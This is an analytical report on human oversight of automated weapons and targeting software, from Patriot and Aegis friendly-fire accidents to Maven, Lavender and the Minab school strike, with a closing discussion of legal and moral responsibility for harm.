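The misidentified friendly flights and the nine real missiles make about 13 targets. Nearly a third of these are friendly, even though the software correctly identifies about 99.99% of friendly flights. Crews who rejected three of the four false targets would still fire at one. The real outcome was similar, with two of Patriot's 11 engagements against friendly aircraft by Hawley's count.

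The calculation treats each flight as one chance of error, which favours the system, because a single aircraft could pass several of the coalition's roughly 60 Patriot fire units. The board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft "in the millions". At one error in 10,000 observations, every million would produce 100 false targets, so the true error rate must have been far lower, or people must have caught most of the errors.

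No affordable trial could have shown that Patriot was accurate enough. The coalition flew about 41,000 flights in the war, so the Army would have needed an error rate below 1 in 41,000 flights to expect fewer than one false target. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence takes three times as many flights, about 123,000, without an error.

Keeping aircraft away from the batteries is much cheaper than changing the software. The board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. If corridors had kept nine in ten flights out of the batteries' range, the expected number of false targets would have fallen from 4.1 to 0.4 with the same software. An official deciding whether to approve such a weapon should therefore ask how many friendly aircraft will fly within its range, as well as how accurate it is.

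Testing had found some of the problems. The board found that the IFF system had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. The board was "puzzled" that the problem had never attracted enough support for a robust fix. The Army also had the early studies of automatic mode and Hawley's 1992 warning. Giving someone the duty and the money to act on the results would have helped more than further testing.

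### What the Army changed

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled the airspace, forbade Patriot crews to fire without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley observes that this practically took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can request authorisation. Similar restrictions were still in place when he wrote in 2017.

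The longer inquiry began in 2004, when Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army Research Laboratory's study, in which Hawley took a leading part, found that the Army had trusted the system naively, had not prepared crews to oversee it, and had not recognised that supervising an automatic weapon is a different job from operating one by hand.

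The Army accepted that the system could be wrong and increased oversight of decisions to fire. It added cases like the 2003 accidents to its training and taught operators how to query the system about a track before believing it.

The Army also restricted automatic mode. A later Army manual, which Brookings describes, allows crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode. Crews may still use automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and usually do. The restriction would not by itself have prevented either shootdown, because it protects an aircraft only if the software has classified it as an aircraft. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and the false track that led to the F/A-18's destruction as a ballistic missile. The extra oversight and the training in querying tracks are more relevant to those errors.

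Fourteen years after the accidents, Hawley was mostly critical of the training. The Army had not substantially lengthened individual courses or whole-crew training, and had mainly added material to old curricula. It had not adopted the new approaches that researchers recommended. Its personnel system still moved operators to other jobs before they became truly proficient, a problem that better courses cannot fix. Most seriously, errors like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of new Patriot software, especially when crews faced unscripted events they had not trained for.

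Hawley's account is the best public evidence on whether the reforms worked, but he gives no error counts and is judging an organisation that had ignored some of his advice. He shows that the problem persisted, though crews may still have improved since 2003.

His experience also raises a problem for Directive 3000.09, which requires "adequate" training before some weapons can be fielded. Hawley writes that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone who supervises a nearly autonomous system, because people are so bad at watching for rare failures. He considers such systems necessary against a mass missile attack, but he wants crews to learn when to trust the machine by working through difficult cases. He also wants developers to test how work is divided between person and machine before they fix the design.

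### The Navy's approach and the USS Vincennes

Aegis can do much the same as Patriot, including firing by itself, but Kahn and her colleagues found that the Navy ran it quite differently. Several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do so manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual told crews that the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment might well be faulty. Army crews had learned to react quickly and trust Patriot.

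Kahn and her co-authors attribute the contrast to the two services' policies and habits, but the systems' designs may also explain part of it. Aegis crews can separately switch on functions that query an aircraft's IFF, assign it an identity, or fire. Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points where an operator can influence an engagement. Army instructors would therefore have had fewer controls to use in teaching the Navy's habits.

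More human involvement did not prevent the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf. An Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the USS Stark, the year before, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas and climbed towards the ship. According to Kahn and her colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system worked correctly and identified a climbing civilian aircraft. But the crew reported a descending military aircraft, and the captain had it shot down, killing all 290 people aboard.

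The crew were under attack, expected an enemy and misread the information they had. Nobody seems to have seen the correct information and decided against it, so this does not appear to be algorithm aversion. A person can be fully in charge of a decision to fire and still be unaware of information the system holds. The display did not help, because it gave altitude as a number and a sailor had to compare successive readings to see whether the aircraft was climbing. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended that the Navy look into showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens.

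The accident led the Navy to start a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, in 1990. In one of its experiments, published in 1999, Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty trained naval teams to change how they coordinated as pressure rose, partly by passing on information before anyone asked for it. The trained teams performed significantly better in simulated engagements than they had before, and better than a control group. This is stronger evidence than the Army has for its reforms, because the researchers used a control group. But they measured performance in a simulator, not how many aircraft crews misidentified at sea.

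The 1991 manual came out three years after the Vincennes accident, which may partly explain the Navy's scepticism about its equipment. The manual also contained a dangerous rule that the crew had to assume an aircraft was an enemy if time was short and it did not return the correct IFF signal.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One hit a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The other passed one or two aircraft lengths behind a second jet. The cruiser had also targeted a third but did not fire at it.

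The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation a year later. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is making a mistake.

The cruiser's IFF system had been breaking down intermittently, and the sailors on watch did not know it was out of action, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that its own helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing its missiles. A radar aircraft overhead was also having trouble.

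Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reconstructs the evening from the 152-page report:

- At about 5 p.m. by the report's clock, which runs on Greenwich time, the carrier launched air strikes against the Houthis in Yemen. The plan for defending the group in the air had not reached every unit.
- From about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m., Link 16 was down.
- The Houthis hit back sooner than expected, and commanders switched some of the strike jets to defending the ships. This surprised the cruiser's captain, who called his superiors to object.
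- As the jets came home, observers on the cruiser believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed. The two F/A-18s appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.
- Between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m., the cruiser fired both missiles. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer on watch for the strike group gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

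Such an order would have had to come within seconds to help the second jet. It would have protected the third sooner.

The investigation found the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". It also found that the crew relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). This was partly an error of omission, because the equipment failed to identify a friendly aircraft rather than wrongly identifying an enemy. People who believed the equipment was working took the missing identification as evidence that the aircraft was not friendly. A clear on-screen warning that IFF was down might have helped more than further training about trust.

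The accident also weakens the idea that the Navy is sceptical and the Army trusting. The Navy's manual had warned 33 years earlier that IFF could fail, yet a Navy crew acted as though it were infallible. Investigators heard from several sailors who knew the equipment was unreliable, but the people who needed that warning had not received it.

### A certified crew that had rarely worked together

*Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, from Task & Purpose, reports an investigation's finding that sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but did not apply the forceful backup that they were "trained on, and certified" to provide. The investigation also found the watch's proficiency deficient. Certification had evidently not established that sailors would challenge a captain during an attack.

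They also covered individual ships' crews, so each crew could be fully qualified without the group having been tested together. The error arose between a cruiser, a carrier and the carrier's aircraft, which had seldom operated together. The cruiser, the Gettysburg, spent only seven of the 45 days before the accident with the strike group. One official told investigators that the group had sailed together for just two days of joint training and had simply worked down a list: "We never really got a chance to learn from the integration."

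A senior Navy official told reporters that fleet commanders do not certify ships to deploy unless they are "manned, trained and equipped" for the mission. But Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed off on the investigation, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that faulty equipment and limited proficiency had created in the group. An admiral who sees one report on equipment and another on training may find each acceptable without noticing that the unreliable equipment requires unusual skill from the crew.

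The U.S. Navy says that it took "accountability actions" over the shootdown but will not disclose them, so it is unclear who was disciplined. The cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, appears to have left in an ordinary handover in January 2025. Some news reports say that the Navy "relieved" him, but the Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) uses that word for a routine change of command, and *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025) reports that he had finished his tour. By contrast, when the Navy removed the carrier's captain after a collision that February, it publicly cited a loss of confidence.

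The IFF fault affected ships across the fleet, and by December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. It had also begun 15 training initiatives and set up an office to apply lessons from accidents to future training. It has published no results for any of these efforts. A useful test would be to switch off IFF without warning during an exercise and record how long each crew takes to notice.

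### Why the accidents cannot give a rate of improvement

| Accident | What testing or review had missed | What training had missed | What the service changed | Public evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | Relatively little; studies and exercises had exposed the weak automatic mode and poor IFF, but nobody fixed them | Questioning the software, and knowing what a launcher order does in each mode | More oversight of firing, lessons based on the accidents, and manual mode against aircraft | Weak; Hawley reported similar errors in operational tests as late as 2017 |
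| USS Vincennes, 1988 | A display that made it hard to see whether an aircraft was climbing | Sharing and checking information under stress | Research on team decisions, and new training methods | Better performance in simulators; no measured effect in combat |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | An IFF software fault across the fleet | Working with the carrier and its aircraft, and challenging a captain | Aegis repairs, 15 training initiatives and an office for lessons | None published |

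A service might reasonably cite the years without another shootdown as proof that its reforms worked. Judging that claim requires knowing how many times crews could have made the same mistake.

Of these cases, only the 2003 campaign has a usable figure, two friendly aircraft shot down in 41,000 sorties. But if shootdowns occur independently, two accidents are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 170,000 sorties to 1 in 5,700, a thirtyfold range.

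If the Army changed nothing and then fought a smaller campaign, with 10,000 friendly sorties near its batteries, it should expect an average of about 0.5 shootdowns at the 2003 rate. It would have about a 61% chance of having none, so a clean record would be the most likely result even without any improvement. If the old rate were known exactly, the Army would need about 61,000 sorties without a shootdown to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen.

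Accident counts can show whether crews improved only if conditions also stay the same. When the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, it removed most opportunities for an accident, so the lack of accidents afterwards is not evidence that crews had become better at recognising aircraft. The Vincennes and Gettysburg accidents, both involving Aegis, were 36 years apart, but Navy cruisers were not under air attack for much of that time. Nobody has published how many airliners and friendly jets Aegis crews identified correctly, so an accident rate cannot be calculated from public data. For the same reason, we cannot tell from the accidents whether the Army's approach or the Navy's is safer.

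Near misses would be a better measure here too. Both systems can record how their software and operators classified each aircraft, and analysts can often establish afterwards what it was. Wrong labels could still become less common because equipment or traffic changed, so the services would also need controlled experiments with crews to isolate the effect of the training.

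## Targeting software in Gaza and Iran

In the air-defence accidents, the software that misidentified aircraft was part of the weapon that fired. Targeting software is used before an attack, often in a headquarters far from any launcher, and the crew that carries out the attack may never see it. Israel used such software in the Gaza war that began in October 2023, and the United States has used it on a large scale against Iran since 28 February 2026.

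### From sensor data to a list of targets

A typical program works in roughly five steps:

1. It gathers satellite pictures, drone video, radar tracks, intercepted calls and written reports, and places them on one map.
2. Learned models label what they find, for example "launcher" or "lorry".
3. It links each find to existing records, such as a database entry that lists a building as a barracks.
4. It ranks the possible targets and may propose a weapon for each.
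5. An officer approves some of them, and the order goes to a unit that can attack.

Analysts can check the labels, lawyers and target specialists can check the list, and a commander can refuse the final proposal. Each check helps only if the person doing it has information from outside the record under review. For example, an officer who sees a photograph of a roof beside the word "barracks" is in effect relying on one source.

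Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the American military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, while fixed sites usually come from lists that staff have compiled over decades. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, maintains the list for Iran, and military lawyers scrutinise it. In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers check each site again. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite pictures pixel by pixel.

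A building can therefore go from the list to a strike without an image-recognition model examining it. The main danger for a fixed site is an outdated record. Suppose that 2 in every 1,000 listed military buildings become schools, clinics or homes each year. If nobody had checked the list for seven years, about 14 in every 1,000 entries would be wrong. If someone had checked every entry within the past year, no more than about 2 in every 1,000 would be wrong. A better image classifier would not change either figure unless somebody ran it on the listed buildings.

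### Reviewing the whole chain

Directive 3000.09 largely excludes this targeting software because the software does not fire weapons. Officials review the missile that is eventually fired, but it will pass its tests if it reliably hits the coordinates it receives, even if a school is at those coordinates.

In July 2026 CSIS proposed treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from detecting something to attacking it, as the weapon. Its definition of an autonomous weapon would cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is the software that commands one. CSIS argues that the directive already defines autonomy by the operator's role rather than what the machine is made of, so limiting the definition to the drone is inconsistent. It also points out that the White House order of June 2026 places accountability at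 every level of command.

The reasoning is sound, but Maven would remain exempt from the senior review as a semi-autonomous system as long as officers still approve each target. The definition is mainly useful for software that takes over that approval, which CSIS expects to happen soon.

CSIS also wants the directive to cover any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction". That wording would certainly cover Maven, but it could also cover a program that translates intercepted calls or calculates fuel. Similarly, Just Security notes that AI agents that draw up courses of action for a commander don't fit clearly into the Pentagon's present categories.

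The chain also keeps changing, which makes it harder to test. According to CSIS, the Army, Navy and Air Force are each building their own systems on top of Maven or beside it. If testers approved one combination of feeds, models and databases in March, headquarters might be using a different one by June.

Testing one kind of decision from start to finish would be more manageable. In an exercise, testers could take a list of 1,000 fixed sites, secretly make 50 entries out of date, and count how many of the 50 reach a launch order. They would also learn at which step people caught the others. They could not learn either of these things by testing the image classifier alone.

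The Senate's draft defence bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the military uses AI to plan attacks, NOTUS reports. That would apply to targeting software whether or not it counts as a weapon, but neither the draft nor the directive explains what the phrase means.

### Maven's speed, accuracy and users

Google built the first Project Maven software but withdrew in 2018 after employees objected, and Palantir, an American data-analysis company, took over the work (Defense One, 2026). The present Maven Smart System puts many kinds of data in one display. Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death* describes a demonstration in which the Pentagon's AI chief showed how users switch the feeds on and off. Albergotti reports that the system can suggest targets, help staff rank them, and calculate the fuel and munitions for an attack.

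The best-known figures on Maven's efficiency come from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people using Maven performed comparably to the American cell of more than 2,000 people that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. They also report that the corps cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. The two staffs differ in size by about the same factor, so both figures may describe the same gain.

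The comparison does not account for the loss of people who could catch a mistake. A cell of 2,000 people handling 1,000 targets has two people per target, while a cell of 20 has one person for every 50 targets. Many of the 2,000 presumably moved data between systems and would never have spotted a mistake, but some might have.

In Iran, Central Command reportedly used Maven to give senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Senior officials said Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

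Staff had chosen many of the targets before the war, so the rate of a thousand strikes in a day, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't measure how much time anyone had to check a target. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators' time for review is "exceedingly small", but nobody has published a figure.

Public evidence on Maven's accuracy is old and unfavorable. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The models have probably improved since then. These percentages also don't distinguish missed vehicles from false alarms, and only false alarms put harmless objects on a target list.

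Even less is public about how Maven's users are trained. No available document seems to specify what they must learn before using it to propose or approve a target, whether there is an exam, or how many have passed one. Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's founding director, told Albergotti that the balance between humans and machines will be crucial in "future training", which suggests that the Pentagon had not settled that balance when the war began.

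Maven also shows how hard it is to decide when to require a review. Central Command was already using it in a war by March 2026, when the Deputy Secretary of Defense made it a program of record, meaning an established program with long-term funding.

### What is known about the strike on Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. O'Connor gives 156 dead, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 182 dead, according to Egypt Independent.

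The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard compound and had once been part of it. Satellite pictures show that builders added separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and a play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The building had therefore been visibly separate for about ten years.

There is strong evidence that an American missile hit the site, although the United States has not formally accepted responsibility. In March an American official said a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The military has acknowledged only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the neighbouring base, according to Airwars. President Trump said in late June, "I don't think it was us", and that he had not read the Pentagon's report, according to an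 Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

In September a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that an American Tomahawk cruise missile had been aimed at the school and that the United States had committed war crimes, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). If the missile was aimed at the school, the people who chose the coordinates could still have believed that the building belonged to the base.

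The Pentagon's investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April. An official told Egypt Independent that the delay since then came from a need to examine the events further, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to O'Connor.

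### What the press reports blame

Without the findings, the public explanations rely on unnamed officials and accounts of how targeting normally works. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and wrote a note, but the note went unseen, partly because the military's systems did not exchange data.

| Explanation | What reporters have been told | What is still unknown |
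|---|---|---|
| Old intelligence | The United States still listed the school as part of a naval facility | When anyone last checked the entry |
| A missed warning | An analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but the note went unseen | Whether anyone had the job of passing such notes to the people who keep the target list |
| A weak final check | Reviewers normally look at each site in the last 24 to 48 hours | Whether they looked at this one, for how long, and with which pictures |
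| Over-reliance on AI | Press reports citing officials include it among the causes | What the software displayed, and whether anyone skipped a check because of it |

These explanations are compatible, and the evidence is strongest for the old intelligence. The New York Times (2026) suggests that one reason nobody had updated the record was that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which concentrated on Iranian missiles and on China and North Korea.

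The evidence for over-reliance on AI is much weaker. Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, blamed the people who build target lists. Much of what they said described usual practice rather than this strike, and they spoke in March, before the investigation had finished. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported in September that a Pentagon investigation had found that AI-assisted targeting and outdated intelligence both contributed.

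"Contributed" could mean several things. A model might have misread an image. Maven might have accurately transferred the old label into a strike plan, only faster than staff used to. Or reviewers might have trusted a polished display without asking how old its data was. Only the last would be automation bias, and the public evidence does not establish any of the three.

Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search could have revealed the school, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. That is true of a program instructed to search the internet or compare pictures, but one that reads only the military's database would have repeated the error.

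*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with American strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021. Those cases show that targeting can fail badly for ordinary human reasons, without such software, but they don't rule out that software contributed to what happened in February 2026.

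The companies have provided little useful information. Outlook India reported that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. According to MyJoyOnline, the head of Palantir's British business has said that militaries decide how to use targeting AI. By November, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026), the company had begun promoting its products partly for their value in protecting civilians.

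Anthropic's language model Claude is one component of Maven, and sources give conflicting accounts of its role. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that it does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest, and Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive told Bloomberg that he does not know whether or how the military used the company's software in the attack. He therefore cannot confirm that the model was harmless.

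The reviews that applied would probably not have caught the error. The Tomahawk has been in service for decades and people choose its targets, so it would not have needed the senior review. Military lawyers would normally have seen the target list, but they rely on its description of each building. Information that contradicted the entry was freely available online and apparently in the military's own files. It is not public how much training or time the last reviewers had, or whether they saw any of that information.

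### The cuts to civilian-harm staff

Before the war, the Pentagon had begun employing specialists to reduce harm to civilians. About 200 people did this work across the department, around 30 of them at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. ProPublica reports that Defense Secretary Hegseth dissolved the mission as he made "lethality" a priority, and that Wes Bryant, a senior adviser, lost his post in spring 2025.

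At Central Command, the cuts reduced a team of ten to one full-time employee. Sources told Harici that the remaining staff did what they could but lacked adequate resources. Meanwhile, officials added hundreds of new sites to the possible target lists in the weeks before the war, and some of the intelligence on existing targets was years old, according to Newswav, which draws on Washington Post reporting.

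This plausibly mattered, because such specialists help planners locate schools and hospitals and have no stake in how many targets a headquarters produces. If each of 1,000 sites needs 30 minutes of checking, ten people working 12 hours a day would finish in just over four days, while one person would need about six weeks.

But nobody has shown that the full team would have checked this school. The record had apparently been wrong for years, including when the team was fully staffed. The cuts removed a chance to catch the error, and the unreleased investigation may show how likely the full team was to catch it.

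Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI tools to include features that prevent such harm, and so do not get them. One obvious feature would be a warning on any target whose record nobody has checked within the past year. Lewis also thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine made the decision. Without those checks, he argues, a military cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

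### Lavender and Gospel

Of Israel's two best-known targeting programs, Gospel recommends buildings and other structures, while Lavender helps to identify people suspected of belonging to armed groups. Maven's detector can find vehicles in images, but membership of an armed group is not visible in a photograph, so Lavender has to infer it from data such as phone contacts and movements.

The most serious claims about Lavender appeared in April 2024 in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said the program had at one point marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army reportedly approved its wide use after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% correct. Some officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising an attack, mainly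 to make sure the target was a man.

If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were wrongly on it. This is a rough estimate, because one officer said the number of names depended on where the army set the threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative. A lower threshold would probably have raised both the number of names and the error rate.

The reported check was also the wrong kind, because an officer could do it perfectly and still miss nearly all of Lavender's errors. Checking someone's sex can reveal that the army is about to attack the wrong member of a household, but it provides no independent evidence that a man belongs to Hamas.

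The Israeli army denied the central claims. It said it does not use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people soldiers may attack. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful, but the officers' claims were about what happened in practice.

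Citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, Kahn and colleagues conclude that the early accounts of decisions made in seconds were probably incorrect. In their view, the army's use of Lavender reflected how much confidence commanders required before an attack under Israel's rules of engagement.

The Post reported that the army had required two pieces of human intelligence to support a prediction from Lavender, but reduced the requirement to one at the start of the war. A soldier told the paper that poorly trained troops had sometimes attacked people without any supporting human intelligence.

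The two accounts call for different remedies. If officers approved names in seconds because they trusted the program too much, better training might have helped. If commanders had decided that one supporting source was enough, a well-trained officer who followed the rules would still have approved the same weakly supported names. Both accounts could be true, in different units or weeks.

Much less is known about Gospel's accuracy. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new system produced 100 a day. There appears to be no published error rate for those targets and no published figure for how long officers spent on each.

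No weapon review of either program is public. Israel has not joined Additional Protocol I, so the treaty's duty to review new weapons and methods of warfare does not bind it, and any review it carried out would be an internal matter. The army has not published a training standard for the officers who used the programs. Outsiders trying to judge how long those officers took have to weigh accounts from unnamed officers against an official denial. Computer logs could settle much of that dispute if they recorded when an officer opened each file, what else the officer consulted and when the approval came, but the army has released none.

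## Assigning responsibility after harm

Investigators can use logs to establish what an officer did before a wrongful death. Deciding whether the officer should be held responsible for the death also requires a judgment about how much a person must know and control for blame to be fair. Some philosophers and lawyers argue that, with autonomous weapons, perhaps nobody knows or controls enough to be blamed fairly.

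### The case for an accountability gap

The problem's usual name comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004). Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely have acted differently. With an ordinary machine, the maker's manual describes what the machine will do, and an operator who uses the machine as the manual specifies accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes, the maker is responsible.

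Matthias's counterexample is a Mars rover that learns from experience which ground is safe to cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator didn't command it to do so. The programmer's method was sound, but the rover applied it to pictures it had gathered after landing. Neither the operator nor the programmer could have predicted the mistake, so Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame either of them.

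Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft run by advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. He argues that blaming its programmers would be fair only if they had been negligent, and that blaming the commander would be unfair if the machine really chose its own targets. Nobody can meaningfully punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it.

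Both arguments are weaker for present weapons. The rover keeps learning while it works, whereas the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires new tests if learning changes how a weapon operates. Sparrow accepts that a commander is responsible for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, just as for an artillery shell that lands in the wrong place. He also accepts that if the makers disclose that a weapon may attack the wrong targets, responsibility passes to those who send it into battle anyway. In practice, makers can disclose this through test reports and training courses.

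Matthias would probably reply that disclosing an error rate is not enough. He argues in a footnote that statistics about a machine do not rule out a particular error, and so do not settle who is responsible for it. This is the most important disagreement for weapons with learned models, because error rates are often the best information anyone has.

Suppose a loitering munition attacked farm machinery in 6 of 40 test flights over farmland at harvest time. A commander who orders ten such flights cannot know which will go wrong, but the chance that at least one will is about 80% (1 − 0.85^10). It seems fair to hold the commander responsible for taking that risk, much as we blame a driver who speeds past a school without knowing which child will step out. If the commander had relied on 300 trials without such an error, in conditions like those of the attack, blaming the commander would be much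 harder to justify.

### The gap in criminal and civil law

Human Rights Watch (2015) makes a legal version of the argument about weapons that select and attack targets without effective human oversight. A crime requires a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind, which a machine cannot have. The group argues that whoever launched the weapon would be directly responsible only if they intended to commit a crime with it.

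Command responsibility makes superiors liable for crimes by subordinates under their effective control if they knew or had reason to know of the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Human Rights Watch argues that this rule would rarely help assign responsibility for harm caused by autonomous weapons, because a weapon cannot commit a crime in the legal sense, no commander can punish it, and it may act too fast for anyone to stop it.

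Civil suits face other barriers, even in the United States, which has a reputation for favouring plaintiffs. The government is generally immune from claims over its policy choices, its combat activities and harm that occurs abroad. The immunity for combat activities prevented relatives of those who died on Iran Air Flight 655, which the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, from suing the United States. It also protected the manufacturer of the ship's air-defence weapon.

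One reply is that comparing the weapon to a subordinate is misleading, because commanders who launch a weapon are acting themselves and have their own duties under the law of war. They can therefore be held responsible for choosing a weapon they did not understand, even if nobody could have predicted its exact mistake. Another reply is that the state can be held responsible when no individual can. Human Rights Watch agrees that state responsibility would be relatively easy to assign, but it considers punishing individuals necessary for deterrence and for doing justice to victims.

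### Who can answer, and for what

To convict an operator of a war crime, prosecutors generally have to prove intent or knowledge, although some tribunals have accepted recklessness. An honest mistake is not enough. Military discipline has a lower threshold. An American service member can be guilty of dereliction of duty for negligently failing to perform a duty that they knew about or should have known about. If training records show that operators practised rejecting tanks whose labels flicker, they can hardly claim later that nobody had told them to do so. If the course left this out, the records help to clear them.

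Commanders, and anyone else who plans or decides on an attack, must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military and must take feasible precautions to spare civilians. SIPRI (2022), a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that some experts would judge a commander's decision by whether a reasonable commander would have done the same with the information available. The law of war does not explicitly require commanders to understand a weapon's technology, and how much they must know is unsettled. Still, a commander who had a page of test results and did not read it has a poor defence, while one who had 90 seconds to act on an ally's software has a better one.

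Human Rights Watch also asks whether one robot's error puts a commander on notice about all robots of the same model. If they run identical software, it surely should, provided that someone tells the commander about the error. Ordinary command responsibility also still covers the crew's conduct, so a commander who knows that operators approve every target without looking, and lets them continue, cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the machine.

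An official who reviews and approves a weapon does not order a particular attack, so they are an unlikely defendant in a war crimes trial. SIPRI describes an unresolved debate about whether the duty to take precautions applies only at the time of the attack or also to earlier stages such as programming. For now, the realistic sanctions for a careless approval are disciplinary, such as a reprimand or removal from the post. These may have little effect on an official who retired years before the weapon failed.

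American courts protect a company that develops a military system from liability if the government approved precise specifications, the system met them, and the company did not deliberately hide a danger it knew about. The company's test records are therefore crucial. According to Human Rights Watch, this defence is weaker if officials approved the design without real scrutiny or bought a standard product. That could matter for drones that companies develop with their own money, although the combat exception might still block a suit.

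A state that breaches an international obligation through conduct attributable to it is responsible for the breach and must make full reparation. The general rules do not require fault, though a particular obligation may. Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, points out that state and individual responsibility apply alongside each other, so a state's compensation to a victim's family does not relieve a reckless commander of individual responsibility.

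States disagree about whether accidental harm breaches international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war. SIPRI quotes the American position that unintended harm from a malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such". Switzerland holds that states remain responsible for unlawful harm from their autonomous weapons, including harm caused by malfunctions. Part of the dispute is whether the ban on attacking civilians covers only deliberate attacks. SIPRI suggests that engineers list and classify possible failures during development, which would at least prevent a government from calling every known fault an accident afterwards.

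States that have joined Additional Protocol I must review new weapons, and all states must teach their forces the law of war. A state that skips a required review or course could therefore also breach its obligations before anyone fires.

| Party | What review files could show | What training records could show |
|---|---|---|
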